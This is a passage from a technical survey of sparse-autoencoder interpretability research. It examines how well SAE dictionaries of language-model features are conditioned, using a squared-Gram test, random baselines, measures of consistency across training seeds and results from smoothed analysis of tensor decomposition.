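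Dorrell shows that in a sufficiently wide SAE, this process can lead to an optimal solution with a separate column for every data point. If a data point activates two columns in different directions, representing it with a single column that points straight at it takes less total activity. In that solution, D describes the sample of activations more than it describes A.

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in a real SAE by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the columns of the first. The first SAE was trained on GPT-2 small and had 49,152 columns. The meta-SAE approximated each one with about four of its own 2,304 directions. The column for Albert Einstein, for instance, was approximately a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, and a few others. Given descriptions of a column's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right column from five candidates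 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance of the columns. We estimate that if the columns were random, four directions from a random list of 2,304 would explain only about 5 percent, so the columns of this SAE are far from random. The unexplained 45 percent corresponds to a typical offset of about 0.67 for a unit-length column. These offsets would count as a large perturbation if they were independent, but they may equally contain patterns that the meta-SAE was too small to capture.

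Leask and colleagues attribute the combinations to the sparsity penalty. The directions in the meta-SAE closely resembled the columns of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which supports their view that large SAEs combine simpler features. But the network could still use a separate Einstein direction that is close to the sum of "scientist" and "German", and we can't tell from the columns of D alone whether it does.

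### Siblings, parents and the squared-Gram test

We can calculate how much a cluster of related directions lowers the score. The figures here are arithmetic, not measurements. Let p be a unit vector for the parent concept. Each child is p plus an offset of length r, at right angles to p and to the offsets of all its siblings. After scaling to unit length, any two siblings have a cosine of 1/(1 + r²). Their squared Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and 1/(1 + r²)² elsewhere, so the score is

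1 − 1/(1 + r²)².

For r = 0.5, the cosine is 0.8 and the score is 0.36. The number of siblings does not matter up to 767, the most whose offsets fit in 768 dimensions.

Clusters like this are not by themselves evidence against the smoothed assumption, because the adversary can place every direction at p and the random perturbations then produce the offsets. An offset of 0.5 corresponds to a perturbation size ρ of 0.5, which is large by the standards of the theorems.

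Adding the parent to the dictionary lowers the score more. With ten children at r = 0.5, the score falls from 0.36 to about 0.05, and with a hundred it falls to about 0.006. The average of the children's products a⊗a is close to a multiple of p⊗p because the offsets largely cancel, and it gets closer as the number of children grows.

Patterns among the offsets can also lower the score. Take four siblings whose offsets are u + v, u − v, −u + v and −u − v, where u and v are orthogonal and equally long, so the four directions form a square. If we add the first and last products and subtract the other two, everything cancels except 4(u⊗v + v⊗u). This remainder is proportional to r², while independent offsets would leave one proportional to r. For small offsets, the score is therefore about 2r⁴ instead of 2r².

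| Offset length r | Cosine between siblings with independent offsets | Score, independent offsets | Score, four siblings in a square | Score, ten independent siblings and their parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |

Patterned offsets are thus most harmful when they are short. At r = 1 the square still scores 0.5, but at r = 0.1 its score is a hundredth of that of independent siblings. The worst case is siblings that tile one continuous feature. Six or more siblings with equally long offsets in a single plane form a cone, as the weekdays do, and score zero whatever the offsets' length.

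Very short offsets seem to be rare, since few columns in the Gemma Scope SAEs had a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97, which corresponds to an offset of about 0.18. Absorption in the "short" example is even milder. If ten word columns each had a cosine of 0.12 with their parent and were otherwise orthogonal, the score including the parent would be about 0.95. With a thousand such columns, it would be about 0.64. The artificial data of Chanin and colleagues, in which the parent and child have equal strengths, exaggerate the effect on conditioning.

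### Hierarchy in the network's own vectors

SAE columns cannot show how the network arranges parents and children, because the sparsity penalty rearranges them. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, therefore studied the model's unembeddings, the vectors it compares with its final activation to score each possible next token. They took 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a kind of" relations, and estimated a vector for each concept in the Gemma model from the unembeddings of the words that fall under it. The 2025 version added LLaMA-3.

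Slides for the same work, by Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025), list which vectors should be orthogonal after a suitable linear change of coordinates:

- A parent is orthogonal to the step from it to a child. For example, "animal" is orthogonal to "mammal" minus "animal".
- A parent is orthogonal to the difference between two of its children, such as "bird" minus "mammal".
- Differences at different levels are orthogonal, such as "animal" minus "plant" and "bird" minus "mammal".
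- Successive steps down the tree are orthogonal, such as "animal" minus "organism" and "mammal" minus "animal".

All the children of "animal" therefore have the same component along the "animal" vector, as in the calculation above. But the list does not include the angle between the offsets of two siblings. The steps from "animal" to "mammal" and from "animal" to "bird" could be at right angles, opposite, or nearly the same, and the conditioning depends on which.

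Park and colleagues also report that simple categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form simplices, shapes that generalize the triangle and the tetrahedron. This does not restrict the sibling vectors much, because any four vectors in general position form the corners of a tetrahedron, whatever their angles. A random arrangement would also produce simplices.

The same doubt applies to the orthogonality. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* describes ablation experiments on these results, and Park replied to the criticism. One problem is that a parent's words include its children's words. Suppose the word vectors are random, so they are nearly orthogonal and equally long, and each concept vector is the plain average of its words. The inner product of a parent's average with a child's average then approximately equals the squared length of the parent's average,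 so the parent is nearly orthogonal to the step towards the child, even though the word vectors carry no meaning.

Park reports a test that removes this overlap by splitting the words used to estimate the vectors. With the split, orthogonality disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. This is good evidence that the orthogonality is not only a by-product of the averages.

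Which explanation is right matters little for the squared-Gram test, because even the artificial pattern is harmless. If a parent is the average of ten orthogonal children of equal length, the eleven directions are linearly dependent, but they still score about 0.68 on the test. The children stay far apart because their offsets from the parent are three times as long as the parent's vector.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, come closer to measuring the geometry of siblings. They start by observing that words close together in WordNet's tree also occur together more often in text. The average association between two words falls roughly exponentially with their distance in the tree, where a parent and child are one step apart and two siblings are two steps apart. Simple word embeddings, such as word2vec, turn these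 associations into inner products between vectors.

Nava and Wyart prove that, for a perfectly regular binary tree, the leading principal components follow the hierarchy from coarse to fine. The first component depends only on depth, the second gives plants and animals opposite signs, and later ones separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. The leading components of both word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B unembeddings, averaged over many sampled trees of 15 words, matched this prediction much better than those of shuffled vectors did.

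Any two different vectors lie on opposite sides of their midpoint, so the opposite signs don't show that siblings have opposite offsets from their parent. Under the exponential formula, with the decay rate that Nava and Wyart fitted to a small tree of organisms, a parent and child have a cosine of 0.29, and two siblings have a cosine of 0.29², or about 0.08. The siblings' cosine is exactly the product of their cosines with the parent, so subtracting each sibling's component along the parent leaves orthogonal remainders.

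Under the fitted formula, siblings are independent, as in our calculation, but their offsets are much longer, about 3.3 times the component along the parent. The full seven-word tree, including "organism" at the root and all other parents, would score about 0.84. If the network's directions followed this formula, ordinary category trees would pose no difficulty for simultaneous diagonalization.

This result has two main weaknesses. First, the formula describes averages, and individual pairs of words deviate from it. Second, Nava and Wyart compared the directions with the largest eigenvalues, while the test depends on the smallest. Two Gram matrices can agree closely on the direction that separates plants from animals and still differ greatly in their conditioning. Checking Gemma would require computing the squared Gram matrix of its vectors directly.

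Nava and Wyart whitened Gemma's unembeddings, rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. They found similar hierarchies without whitening. But whitening changes the angles between vectors, so a good score in whitened coordinates does not guarantee a good score in the original space.

Also, SAEs usually decompose activations, not unembeddings. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that Park and colleagues' method covers only the unembedding layer and only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it cannot represent "Babe Ruth" as an instance of "baseball player". Nava and Wyart's measurements have the same limitation, since they give each word a single vector regardless of context.

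### Do real features form parallelograms?

We have reasons to expect dependent offsets in language models. In the classic example, the step from "man" to "woman" resembles the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words roughly form a parallelogram. Nava and Wyart cite Korchinski and colleagues, who argue that such parallelograms must occur in word embeddings if attributes such as gender control which words occur together. A vocabulary in which several attributes combine freely would contain many interlocking parallelograms.

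*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) searches for parallelograms among the columns of SAEs. The researchers calculated the difference between every pair of columns and grouped similar differences, since opposite sides of a parallelogram have the same difference vector. Their first search found mostly noise. They then examined the model's activations in early layers, where groups of four related words were also usually far from forming parallelograms.

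The parallelograms became much clearer after the researchers used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups, to remove what they call distractor dimensions. The parallelograms come from activations, so they are evidence about the network and are not produced by an SAE's penalty. But some of the improvement may come from the method itself, because it picks directions in which the differences in each group agree.

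Conditioning depends more on the full vectors than on the parallelogram they form in a few selected dimensions, and the distractors may help. Four siblings in a square with r = 0.5 score 0.08. If each one also has an independent component of length 0.5 in another direction, the score rises to 0.36. The distractors that hid the parallelograms from the first search could therefore be the independent displacements that smoothed analysis requires. They would help less if they followed a pattern, for instance if "man" and "king" shared one distractor and "woman" and "queen" shared another.

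## How far from random are the dictionaries measured so far?

The scores in the last three sections are for idealized shapes such as flat circles and exact pairs. Measurements of the whole dictionaries of trained models are coarser, and most give the average or the largest cosine between columns. The averages are often close to those of random directions, but this is limited evidence for the smoothed assumption, because a dictionary can have the same average as a random one and still score zero on the squared-Gram test.

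### Average overlaps in the output layer

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied the unembeddings (the output vectors, one per token) of four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They scaled the vectors to unit length and calculated the average squared cosine between pairs of them, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/n as the width n grew. These vectors are the network's own weights, so no SAE could have distorted them.

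The result is weak evidence of randomness, even though random unit vectors have an average squared cosine of exactly 1/n. No arrangement of m unit vectors can have an average below (m − n)/(n(m − 1)), the square of the Welch bound. For GPT-2 small, with 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, this minimum is 98.5 percent of the random value. Any tight frame of unit vectors reaches the minimum. For example, a dictionary that repeats one orthonormal basis 32 times reaches it, even though each direction has 31 exact copies and the squared-Gram score is zero.

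The average mainly measures how evenly the directions fill the space. If the directions occupied only half the dimensions, the average would be about 2/n. The 1/n trend therefore suggests that the directions occupy a similar share of the dimensions as models get wider. The average cannot distinguish random directions from highly regular ones. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that Gaussian random matrices and some equiangular tight frames have similar Gram matrices, with small off-diagonal entries that average zero.

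Liu and colleagues did find a departure from randomness in a toy model whose features differed in frequency. The more frequent features had longer vectors, their average squared overlap was close to the minimum, and they were closer to an equiangular tight frame than the random initial weights were. The rarer features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps. The well-separated group contained at most about n²/2 features, close to the limit of n(n + 1)/2 on independent products a⊗a. If language models behave similarly, training would improve frequent features' results on the squared-Gram test, and any problems would be more likely among the rare ones.

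However, output vectors are an imperfect guide to the feature dictionary. They correspond to tokens, not to features such as "is written in French". The cosines between them also depend partly on a shared offset that has no effect on the model's predictions, because adding the same vector to every output vector changes all tokens' scores by the same amount.

### The largest overlap

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, checked the coherence of an SAE dictionary rather than its average overlap. They trained an SAE with 2,048 columns on activations from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning. They used one activation per reasoning step from the model's solutions to 500 mathematics problems. They wanted to support a recovery theorem that requires the coherence μ to be below 1 and the number of active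 columns to be below c/μ, for some constant c. They report that the dictionary meets both conditions.

This check is weak evidence of good conditioning, because any dictionary without parallel columns has a coherence below 1, and the second condition has no definite meaning without a value for c. Zhang and colleagues also tested the learned dictionary D in place of the network's dictionary A, and justified this by D's low reconstruction error. As the first section showed, good reconstruction is not evidence that D matches A. For comparison, we estimate that 2,048 random directions in this model's 1,536 dimensions would have a coherence of about 0.13.

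A low enough coherence μ guarantees a positive squared-Gram score. For a dictionary with m columns, the off-diagonal entries of the squared Gram matrix lie between 0 and μ², so its smallest eigenvalue is at least 1 − mμ²/2. This is positive if μ is below √(2/m), or 0.031 for 2,048 columns. The coordinate axes and Hadamard columns from the second section lie exactly on this limit and score zero. Most SAEs have more than about three times as many columns as dimensions, and at that size the Welch bound keeps μ above the limit, so coherence alone cannot guarantee a positive score.

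### Columns that are active together

A more detailed measurement comes from *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, which examines groups of columns that an SAE tends to use together. It starts from a standard condition in compressed sensing. A dictionary D has the restricted isometry property at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most a given number of active entries. If δ is small, every group of that many columns is close to orthogonal. Nobody can check this directly for a real SAE, because 4,096 columns form more than 10⁹⁶ groups of 40. The researchers therefore require the inequality only for groups that occur in the data, where a group consists of all the columns active on either of two inputs. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property.

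To measure it, they take a group of s unit-length columns and calculate the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₛ of its Gram matrix. The eigenvalues always average 1, and they all equal 1 if the columns are orthogonal. The measure is their average squared deviation from 1:

R = (1/s) Σᵢ (λᵢ − 1)².

Trying all pairs of inputs would take too long, so the researchers build each group from a single input. If the SAE normally keeps k active columns, they take the 2k columns with the largest encoder readings before the SAE discards half. The additional columns tend to point in similar directions to the k that the SAE keeps, so the researchers are deliberately choosing groups that are likely to overlap.

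The researchers applied this to layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small language model with 768 dimensions. Their SAEs had 4,096 columns, with 40 active at a time, so each group had 80 columns. R was 0.183 for both a TopK SAE and an AbsTopK SAE, which allows negative strengths. R fell to 0.114 for iSAE, an AbsTopK SAE trained with an added penalty on R. For the vision model DINOv2, R was 0.163 for the TopK SAE, 0.159 for the AbsTopK SAE and 0.130 for iSAE.

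### The random baseline

To interpret these values, we need to know R for random directions. The following derivation is our own arithmetic. The squared eigenvalues of a Gram matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries. The s diagonal entries are all 1, so

R = (s − 1) × (average squared cosine between two different columns).

For random directions in 768 dimensions the average squared cosine is 1/768. The baseline for groups of 80 columns is therefore 79/768, or 0.103.

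*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs on synthetic data generated from 4,096 random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, and the results agree with this figure. The best SAE reconstructed the data almost perfectly and had an R of 0.102. The other SAEs had R values between 0.098 and 0.106.

In the selected groups, the average squared cosine is about 1.8 times the random value for the Pythia dictionary, about 1.6 times for DINOv2 and about 1.1 times for the Pythia iSAE. A typical cosine in the Pythia dictionary is 0.048, compared with a random value of 0.036.

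At least three kinds of geometry could produce the Pythia figure:

- The columns could be random but fill the space unevenly. Random directions in a 431-dimensional subspace would give R = 0.183. The full dictionary would still have a squared-Gram score of about 0.6, compared with about 0.78 for random directions in all 768 dimensions.
- Each group of 80 could contain about three exact duplicates or opposite pairs and be random otherwise. The score would then be zero.
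- Every column could have about 3 percent of its squared length along one shared direction, which would hardly affect the score.

Selecting overlapping groups may also explain some of the excess. Opposite columns probably do not, because AbsTopK has the same R as TopK even though it removes the main reason for an SAE to learn them.

### Why the average can hide a failure

The smoothed theorems depend on the smallest singular value of all the products together, and an average over groups of 80 columns is weak evidence about it. For example, in the dictionary of axes and Hadamard columns, a group with 40 columns from each basis has R = 0.052, half the random value, because columns within each basis are orthogonal. The dictionary would appear better conditioned than a random one, but the products of all 1,536 columns are linearly dependent.

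If a group of columns is well conditioned, the products of its columns are too. By a standard result about entry-by-entry products of matrices, squaring each entry of the group's Gram matrix does not lower its smallest eigenvalue. This guarantee does not extend to the whole dictionary, because a dependence can involve thousands of columns with a tiny coefficient on each.

Failures that involve only a few columns are just as easy to miss. One exact antipodal pair in a dictionary of 4,096 columns raises the average squared cosine by less than 0.01 percent. Even within a single random group of 80 columns, the eigenvalues range from about 0.46 to 1.75, much further from 1 than their typical deviation of 0.32.

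R can also mislead us about A. In a second synthetic experiment, the researchers drew the true directions from a mixture of clusters. The SAE that reconstructed this data best had R = 0.230, which is probably close to the value for the true dictionary. TopK had only 0.120, and iSAE had 0.095, slightly below the random baseline. The penalty had made the learned dictionary look random although the true one was clustered. The same effect may explain the value of 0.114 for Pythia.

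The Pythia activations constrain this property only loosely. Adding the penalty to AbsTopK reduced the excess over the random baseline from 78 percent to 11 percent, while the squared reconstruction error rose only from 0.177 to 0.179. The two dictionaries therefore describe the same activations almost equally well, although their geometry clearly differs.

### When must two dictionaries agree?

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* contains two theorems that link conditioning to identifiability. The first, an impossibility result, constructs a dictionary for which any sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that sometimes activates different columns. For example, if the columns are four directions in a plane and two are active per input, any point in the plane is a combination of the first two and also of the last two, so an encoder can use either pair. Training runs that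 learn the same dictionary can therefore still produce different codes.

The second theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs trained on the same data must have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign:

- **Conditioning.** Both dictionaries have the approximate restricted isometry property at some level δ below 1.
- **Richness.** For every column, there are two inputs whose active groups have only that column in common. For any two columns, there are two inputs with no active columns in common, each of which activates one of the two.
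- **Diversity.** Whenever a group of k columns is active, its strengths can vary in all k dimensions. They must fill a region of positive volume.
- **Accuracy.** The reconstruction error stays below a certain bound on every input.

The proof uses the fact that each group of k columns spans a flat patch of activation space. If the errors are small and the patches are well separated, each patch of the first SAE must nearly coincide with a patch of the second. Two patches that share one column intersect in a line along that column, so the intersections identify the individual columns. The researchers later checked the argument with Lean, a proof checker, and found that their original diversity condition was too weak. The version above includes the correction. The formal proof covers the main argument but assumes some consequences of the new condition.

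Feature hierarchies conflict with the richness condition. If "bird" never occurs without "animal", any two inputs that activate "bird" also share "animal". However, the theorem concerns the SAEs' codes, and absorption tends to remove such pairs from the codes. Two SAEs could therefore meet the condition and agree with each other even if the network's own features violate it. The researchers acknowledge this and claim only that repeated training gives consistent results, not that it finds the true features.

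Current SAEs are far from meeting the theorem's accuracy condition. With 40 active columns, activations of length 1 and orthogonal columns, we calculate that the theorem allows an error of at most about 0.7 percent of the activation's length. Worse conditioning lowers this limit. The Pythia iSAE's squared error of 0.179 corresponds to a typical error of 42 percent. The theorem explains why good conditioning could make SAEs more consistent, but it does not guarantee consistency for any of the SAEs trained on real activations.

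### Do different training runs agree?

The researchers also measured consistency directly, by training several SAEs with different random seeds. They matched the columns of each pair of SAEs one to one by cosine similarity and averaged the absolute cosines. To compare codes, they divided the number of columns active in both SAEs by the number active in at least one. They made this comparison once with codes from the SAEs' own encoders and once with codes from orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard decoding method that uses only the dictionary and adds one column at a time.

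| Data and SAE | R | Squared error | Dictionary agreement | Code agreement, own encoder | Code agreement, matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TopK | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Pythia, AbsTopK | 0.183 | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Pythia, iSAE | 0.114 | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Pythia, iSAE with multi-step encoder | 0.132 | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Random directions, TopK | 0.098 | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
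| Random directions, iSAE with multi-step encoder | 0.102 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

We estimate that two unrelated random dictionaries of this size would have an agreement of only about 0.14, so the Pythia SAEs are clearly converging on common directions, though not very precisely. An average cosine of 0.81 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees. For TopK, a code agreement of 0.40 means that two SAEs share roughly 23 of their 40 active columns.

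Better conditioning had mixed effects on the consistency of the codes. Adding the penalty on R made the codes from matching pursuit more consistent, which suggests that conditioning matters when a decoder works from the dictionary alone. The codes from the SAE's own encoder became more consistent on DINOv2 but less consistent on Pythia. The multi-step encoder, which refines the code in five rounds, had the lowest error on Pythia and also the lowest agreement. The researchers suspect that training fails to find the best solution. They also mention that 4,096 columns may be too few to represent the activations adequately.

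On the synthetic data, TopK's R of 0.098 is close to the random baseline, but separate runs found quite different dictionaries, so a random-looking R is not a reliable sign of success. The strengths in this data could be negative, so TopK would have needed two columns for each true direction.

Two earlier studies disagree about whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds learn similar dictionaries. Song and colleagues (2025) argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that TopK SAEs can learn stable dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported the opposite in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, the studies disagree partly because dictionaries can be fairly stable while the codes are not. The Pythia results fit this explanation.

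Disagreement between seeds also affects what we could learn about A from a squared-Gram test on D. Suppose two SAEs estimate the same true direction with independent errors, and their estimates have a cosine of 0.81. Each estimate would be about 26 degrees from the truth. If A contained two identical or exactly opposite directions, their estimates within one SAE would have an absolute cosine of about 0.81 and a score of about 0.34, although the true score is zero. Training errors can therefore act like the random perturbation in smoothed analysis and make D look better conditioned than A. This calculation is rough, because an average cosine of 0.81 could also come from a mixture of columns that agree almost perfectly and columns that barely agree.

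### Can random directions do as well?

Another possible source of randomness in D is its random initial weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) noticed that the loss of an SAE levels off early in training, while its columns are still near their random starting points. To find out how much the learned directions matter, they trained SAEs with 73,728 columns on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and restricted how the columns could change. In one version, the columns stayed fixed at their random values and only the encoder learned. In a "soft-frozen" version, each column had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it could turn by at most 37 degrees.

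Reconstruction quality depended strongly on the column directions. With 160 active columns, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 85 percent of the variance, while the SAE with fixed columns explained 58 percent. The soft-frozen SAE explained 79 percent, so turning the columns by up to 37 degrees was enough to close more than three quarters of the gap.

The versions differed little on other evaluations. When a language model wrote a description of each column and then used it to predict where the column was active, it was right 90 percent of the time for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and 88 percent for the soft-frozen one. In a test of how well a single column identifies concepts such as sentiment or programming language, fixed random columns and ordinary ones both reached 70 percent accuracy at 225 active columns. In tests of editing one fact about a city without changing others, the soft-frozen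 SAE did as well as the ordinary one, but the one with fixed columns did worse.

A soft-frozen dictionary would probably do well on the squared-Gram test for reasons unrelated to the network. Two columns that start at right angles always stay at least 16 degrees apart, so exact duplicates are nearly impossible. The smoothed theorems also don't apply, even though much of each direction is random, because smoothed analysis adds the randomness last, whereas here the directions start random and training then moves them.

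Some ordinary SAEs move farther from their starting points than this. Separate runs of the Pythia SAEs shared only the data and the training method, so they could reach an agreement of 0.81 only if training moved most columns a long way. But those SAEs had about five columns per dimension, while the Gemma SAEs had 32. With more columns, some random column is more likely to start near a useful direction, so larger SAEs may keep more of their initial randomness.

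Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs can find a random dictionary. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and generated data with an average of 20 active features, all with positive strengths and independent of each other. We estimate that this dictionary has a squared-Gram score of about 0.04, which is low because 3,200 is a large share of the 5,050 independent products that 100 dimensions allow. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the features. Three other types of SAE recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. For the BatchTopK SAE, for instance, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any column.

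When the frequencies varied over several orders of magnitude, as they do in language models, TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other SAEs recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the features they found were among the most frequent. An SAE can therefore fail even when the feature directions are random, the codes are independent, and the SAE has exactly the right number of columns. So if SAEs fail to recover a language model's features, that alone is not evidence that the features are badly placed.

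### SAEs on untrained networks

The text itself might also produce features that look meaningful. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models of different sizes with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, descriptions of the columns predicted their activity about equally well for the trained and random versions. The gap was wider for smaller models. In a control where each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, the descriptions predicted activity little better than guessing.

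Most columns in the random networks responded to one or a few tokens, while columns in later layers of the trained network responded to a wider range, which suggests more abstract features. Heap and colleagues think that the random networks may largely preserve the sparse structure of the text.

In one of these random versions, Heap and colleagues replaced all the weights, including the token embeddings, with independent Gaussian numbers, so the tokens' directions at the input were random. This version is a useful reference for the smoothed assumption because an SAE trained on it shows what D looks like when A starts out random and the text and SAE training are the same as for the trained network. Clusters and duplicates that appear in D for both networks probably come from the text or the SAE, so those that appear only for the trained network are better evidence about A.

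### How to test a real dictionary

The squared-Gram test would answer the question of conditioning more directly than averages do, and it is cheap to run. For an SAE with m columns, the procedure could be as follows:

1. **Prepare the columns.** Remove any column that is never active on a large sample of text, and scale the others to unit length. List all pairs with an absolute cosine near 1, because each such pair already forces the score close to zero.

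2. **Compute the score.** With 4,096 columns, the squared Gram matrix takes up about 130 megabytes and an ordinary computer can find its smallest eigenvalue quickly. With 73,728 columns it would take up 43 gigabytes, but there is no need to store it. Standard eigenvalue methods only have to multiply it by vectors. To multiply it by a vector v, form the n × n matrix M = Σᵢ vᵢdᵢdᵢᵀ, where dᵢ is column i. Entry j of the result is then dⱼᵀMdⱼ.

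3. **Compare it with random dictionaries.** Uniformly random directions would score about 0.78 for 4,096 columns in 768 dimensions, and about 0.69 for 73,728 columns in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. A second baseline should use random directions with the same covariance as the activations. It shows how much of any shortfall comes from the uneven use of dimensions alone.

4. **Locate the failure.** The eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue shows which columns cause it. Large entries on two columns indicate a near-duplicate, and large entries on seven might indicate the weekdays. If the entries are spread over thousands of columns, the problem affects the whole dictionary. If the squared Gram matrix H is invertible, 1/(H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ is the squared distance from the product dⱼ⊗dⱼ to the span of the others. This leave-one-out distance gives a separate result for each column, so we can see whether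 a low score reflects a few bad columns or most of the dictionary.

5. **Convert it to a perturbation size.** Set the score equal to 2ρ², as for slightly displaced pairs, pentagons and flat circles, and solve for ρ. This conversion is too pessimistic for large clusters and for siblings in a square, whose scores fall faster as ρ shrinks.

6. **Repeat it with the controls.** Run the test on SAEs with other seeds, on SAEs with soft-frozen columns, and on an SAE trained on a random copy of the network. Columns that recur across seeds are the best candidates for directions in A.

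The order-four methods would also require testing the pair terms. This calculation is much larger, since 4,096 columns have about 8.4 million pairs, but one could start with groups of columns found to be nearly dependent in the first test.

A good score would not show that A is well conditioned, because random initial weights and training errors can both improve the score of D. A bad score may come from splitting or absorption. For concepts researchers can label, it would help to apply the same test to directions estimated without an SAE. One could average the activations for each weekday over many contexts, subtract the average activation over all the text, and compute the score of the seven resulting directions. Subtracting the average of the seven days instead would make the directions add up to zero and remove any component they share, which would change the angles that the test measures.

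## Do trained networks meet the other assumptions?

Even with a perfectly conditioned dictionary, the guarantees still require a source of random displacement, independent codes, small errors and enough samples. They apply to tensor algorithms, not to SAEs.

### How random does the perturbation have to be?

The perturbation can be discrete instead of Gaussian. *Smoothed Analysis of Discrete Tensor Decomposition and Assemblies of Neurons* (Anari, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of the theorem for perturbations that take only a few values. Its example comes from neuroscience, where an assembly is a set of neurons that fire together when someone perceives or imagines a particular thing, such as the Eiffel Tower. Assemblies for related things overlap. Neurons that belong to exactly the same assemblies form a class, which can be described by a list of zeros and ones with one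 entry per assembly. If experiments measure how many neurons each group of ℓ assemblies shares, the results form a tensor of order ℓ with one term per class. Decomposing this tensor gives the complete pattern of overlaps.

In their smoothed model, an adversary writes the lists, and each entry is then flipped at random with probability q. The general condition is that each coordinate stays uncertain even when all the others are known. This means that, for some width δ and some probability p below 1, no interval from t − δ to t + δ contains the coordinate with probability greater than p, given the others. Random flips satisfy this with δ = 1/2 and p equal to the larger of q and 1 − q.

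Anari and colleagues study vectors made of ℓ blocks with n coordinates each. They prove that for at most (cn)^ℓ such vectors, the smallest singular value of the product matrix is at least (δ/n)^ℓ, except with probability at most n^(2ℓ)·p^((1−c)n). We can apply this to 24,576 lists of 768 zeros and ones, each split into two halves. If q = 0.2, the smallest singular value is at least 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, except with probability at most about 2 × 10⁻¹². If q = 0.1, the bound on the failure probability is 0.87, which is almost useless.

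The condition still excludes some kinds of noise. If the noise moves a vector only within a fixed plane, two coordinates are generally enough to determine all the others, so p = 1. Each vector also needs its own randomness, because the proof deals with one vector at a time and holds all the others fixed.

### Does training leave any randomness?

The most obvious source of randomness in the feature directions is the random initial weights. At the start of training, the directions in a toy model are independent Gaussian vectors, which is more randomness than any theorem in smoothed analysis requires. The question is how much of this randomness remains after training.

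In small toy models, almost none does. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) analyses the ReLU model with two dimensions, in the limit where each input contains exactly one feature. It proves that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. For five to eight features, the polygon that includes every feature is also non-degenerate, which means that every small change to the weights, except rotating the whole polygon, affects the loss to second order.

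With six features, the model has 18 parameters: 12 coordinates and six biases. At the hexagon, the loss is sensitive to 17 combinations of them, and the remaining one is the rotation. The pentagon omits one feature, and that feature's three parameters are also free. In experiments, training often stayed near a simple arrangement for a while, then suddenly moved to a more complex one with a lower loss.

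If training settles at a minimum of this kind, a deviation along a direction with curvature h shrinks roughly like exp(−ht) over training time t. The initial randomness that remains, such as the rotation of the polygon, does not change the squared-Gram score.

Initial randomness can even create the degeneracy that smoothing is supposed to remove. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Random initialization sometimes assigned several features to the same neuron, and training then strengthened the overlap. Shi and colleagues note that a sparsity penalty or noise can preserve this overlap. If two features end up entirely on one neuron, their directions are identical or opposite, and the squared-Gram score is zero either way.

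Gradient noise is a second possible source of randomness. Each training step uses a small random batch of data, so the weights keep moving after the loss has levelled off. With a fixed learning rate η, the variance of a deviation settles at about ηs²/(2h), where s² is the variance of the gradient and h is the curvature of the loss. Training usually ends with a learning rate close to zero, which removes most of this variance.

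The noise is also not independent across directions. In the toy model, the gradient for aᵢ on one input is a combination of the activation x and the directions of features that the model reads wrongly. Therefore, if each input contains one feature, all updates to a pentagon stay in its plane, where displacements cannot raise the score above zero. Inputs with several features can push the directions out of the plane. Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each coordinate separately, can also do this.

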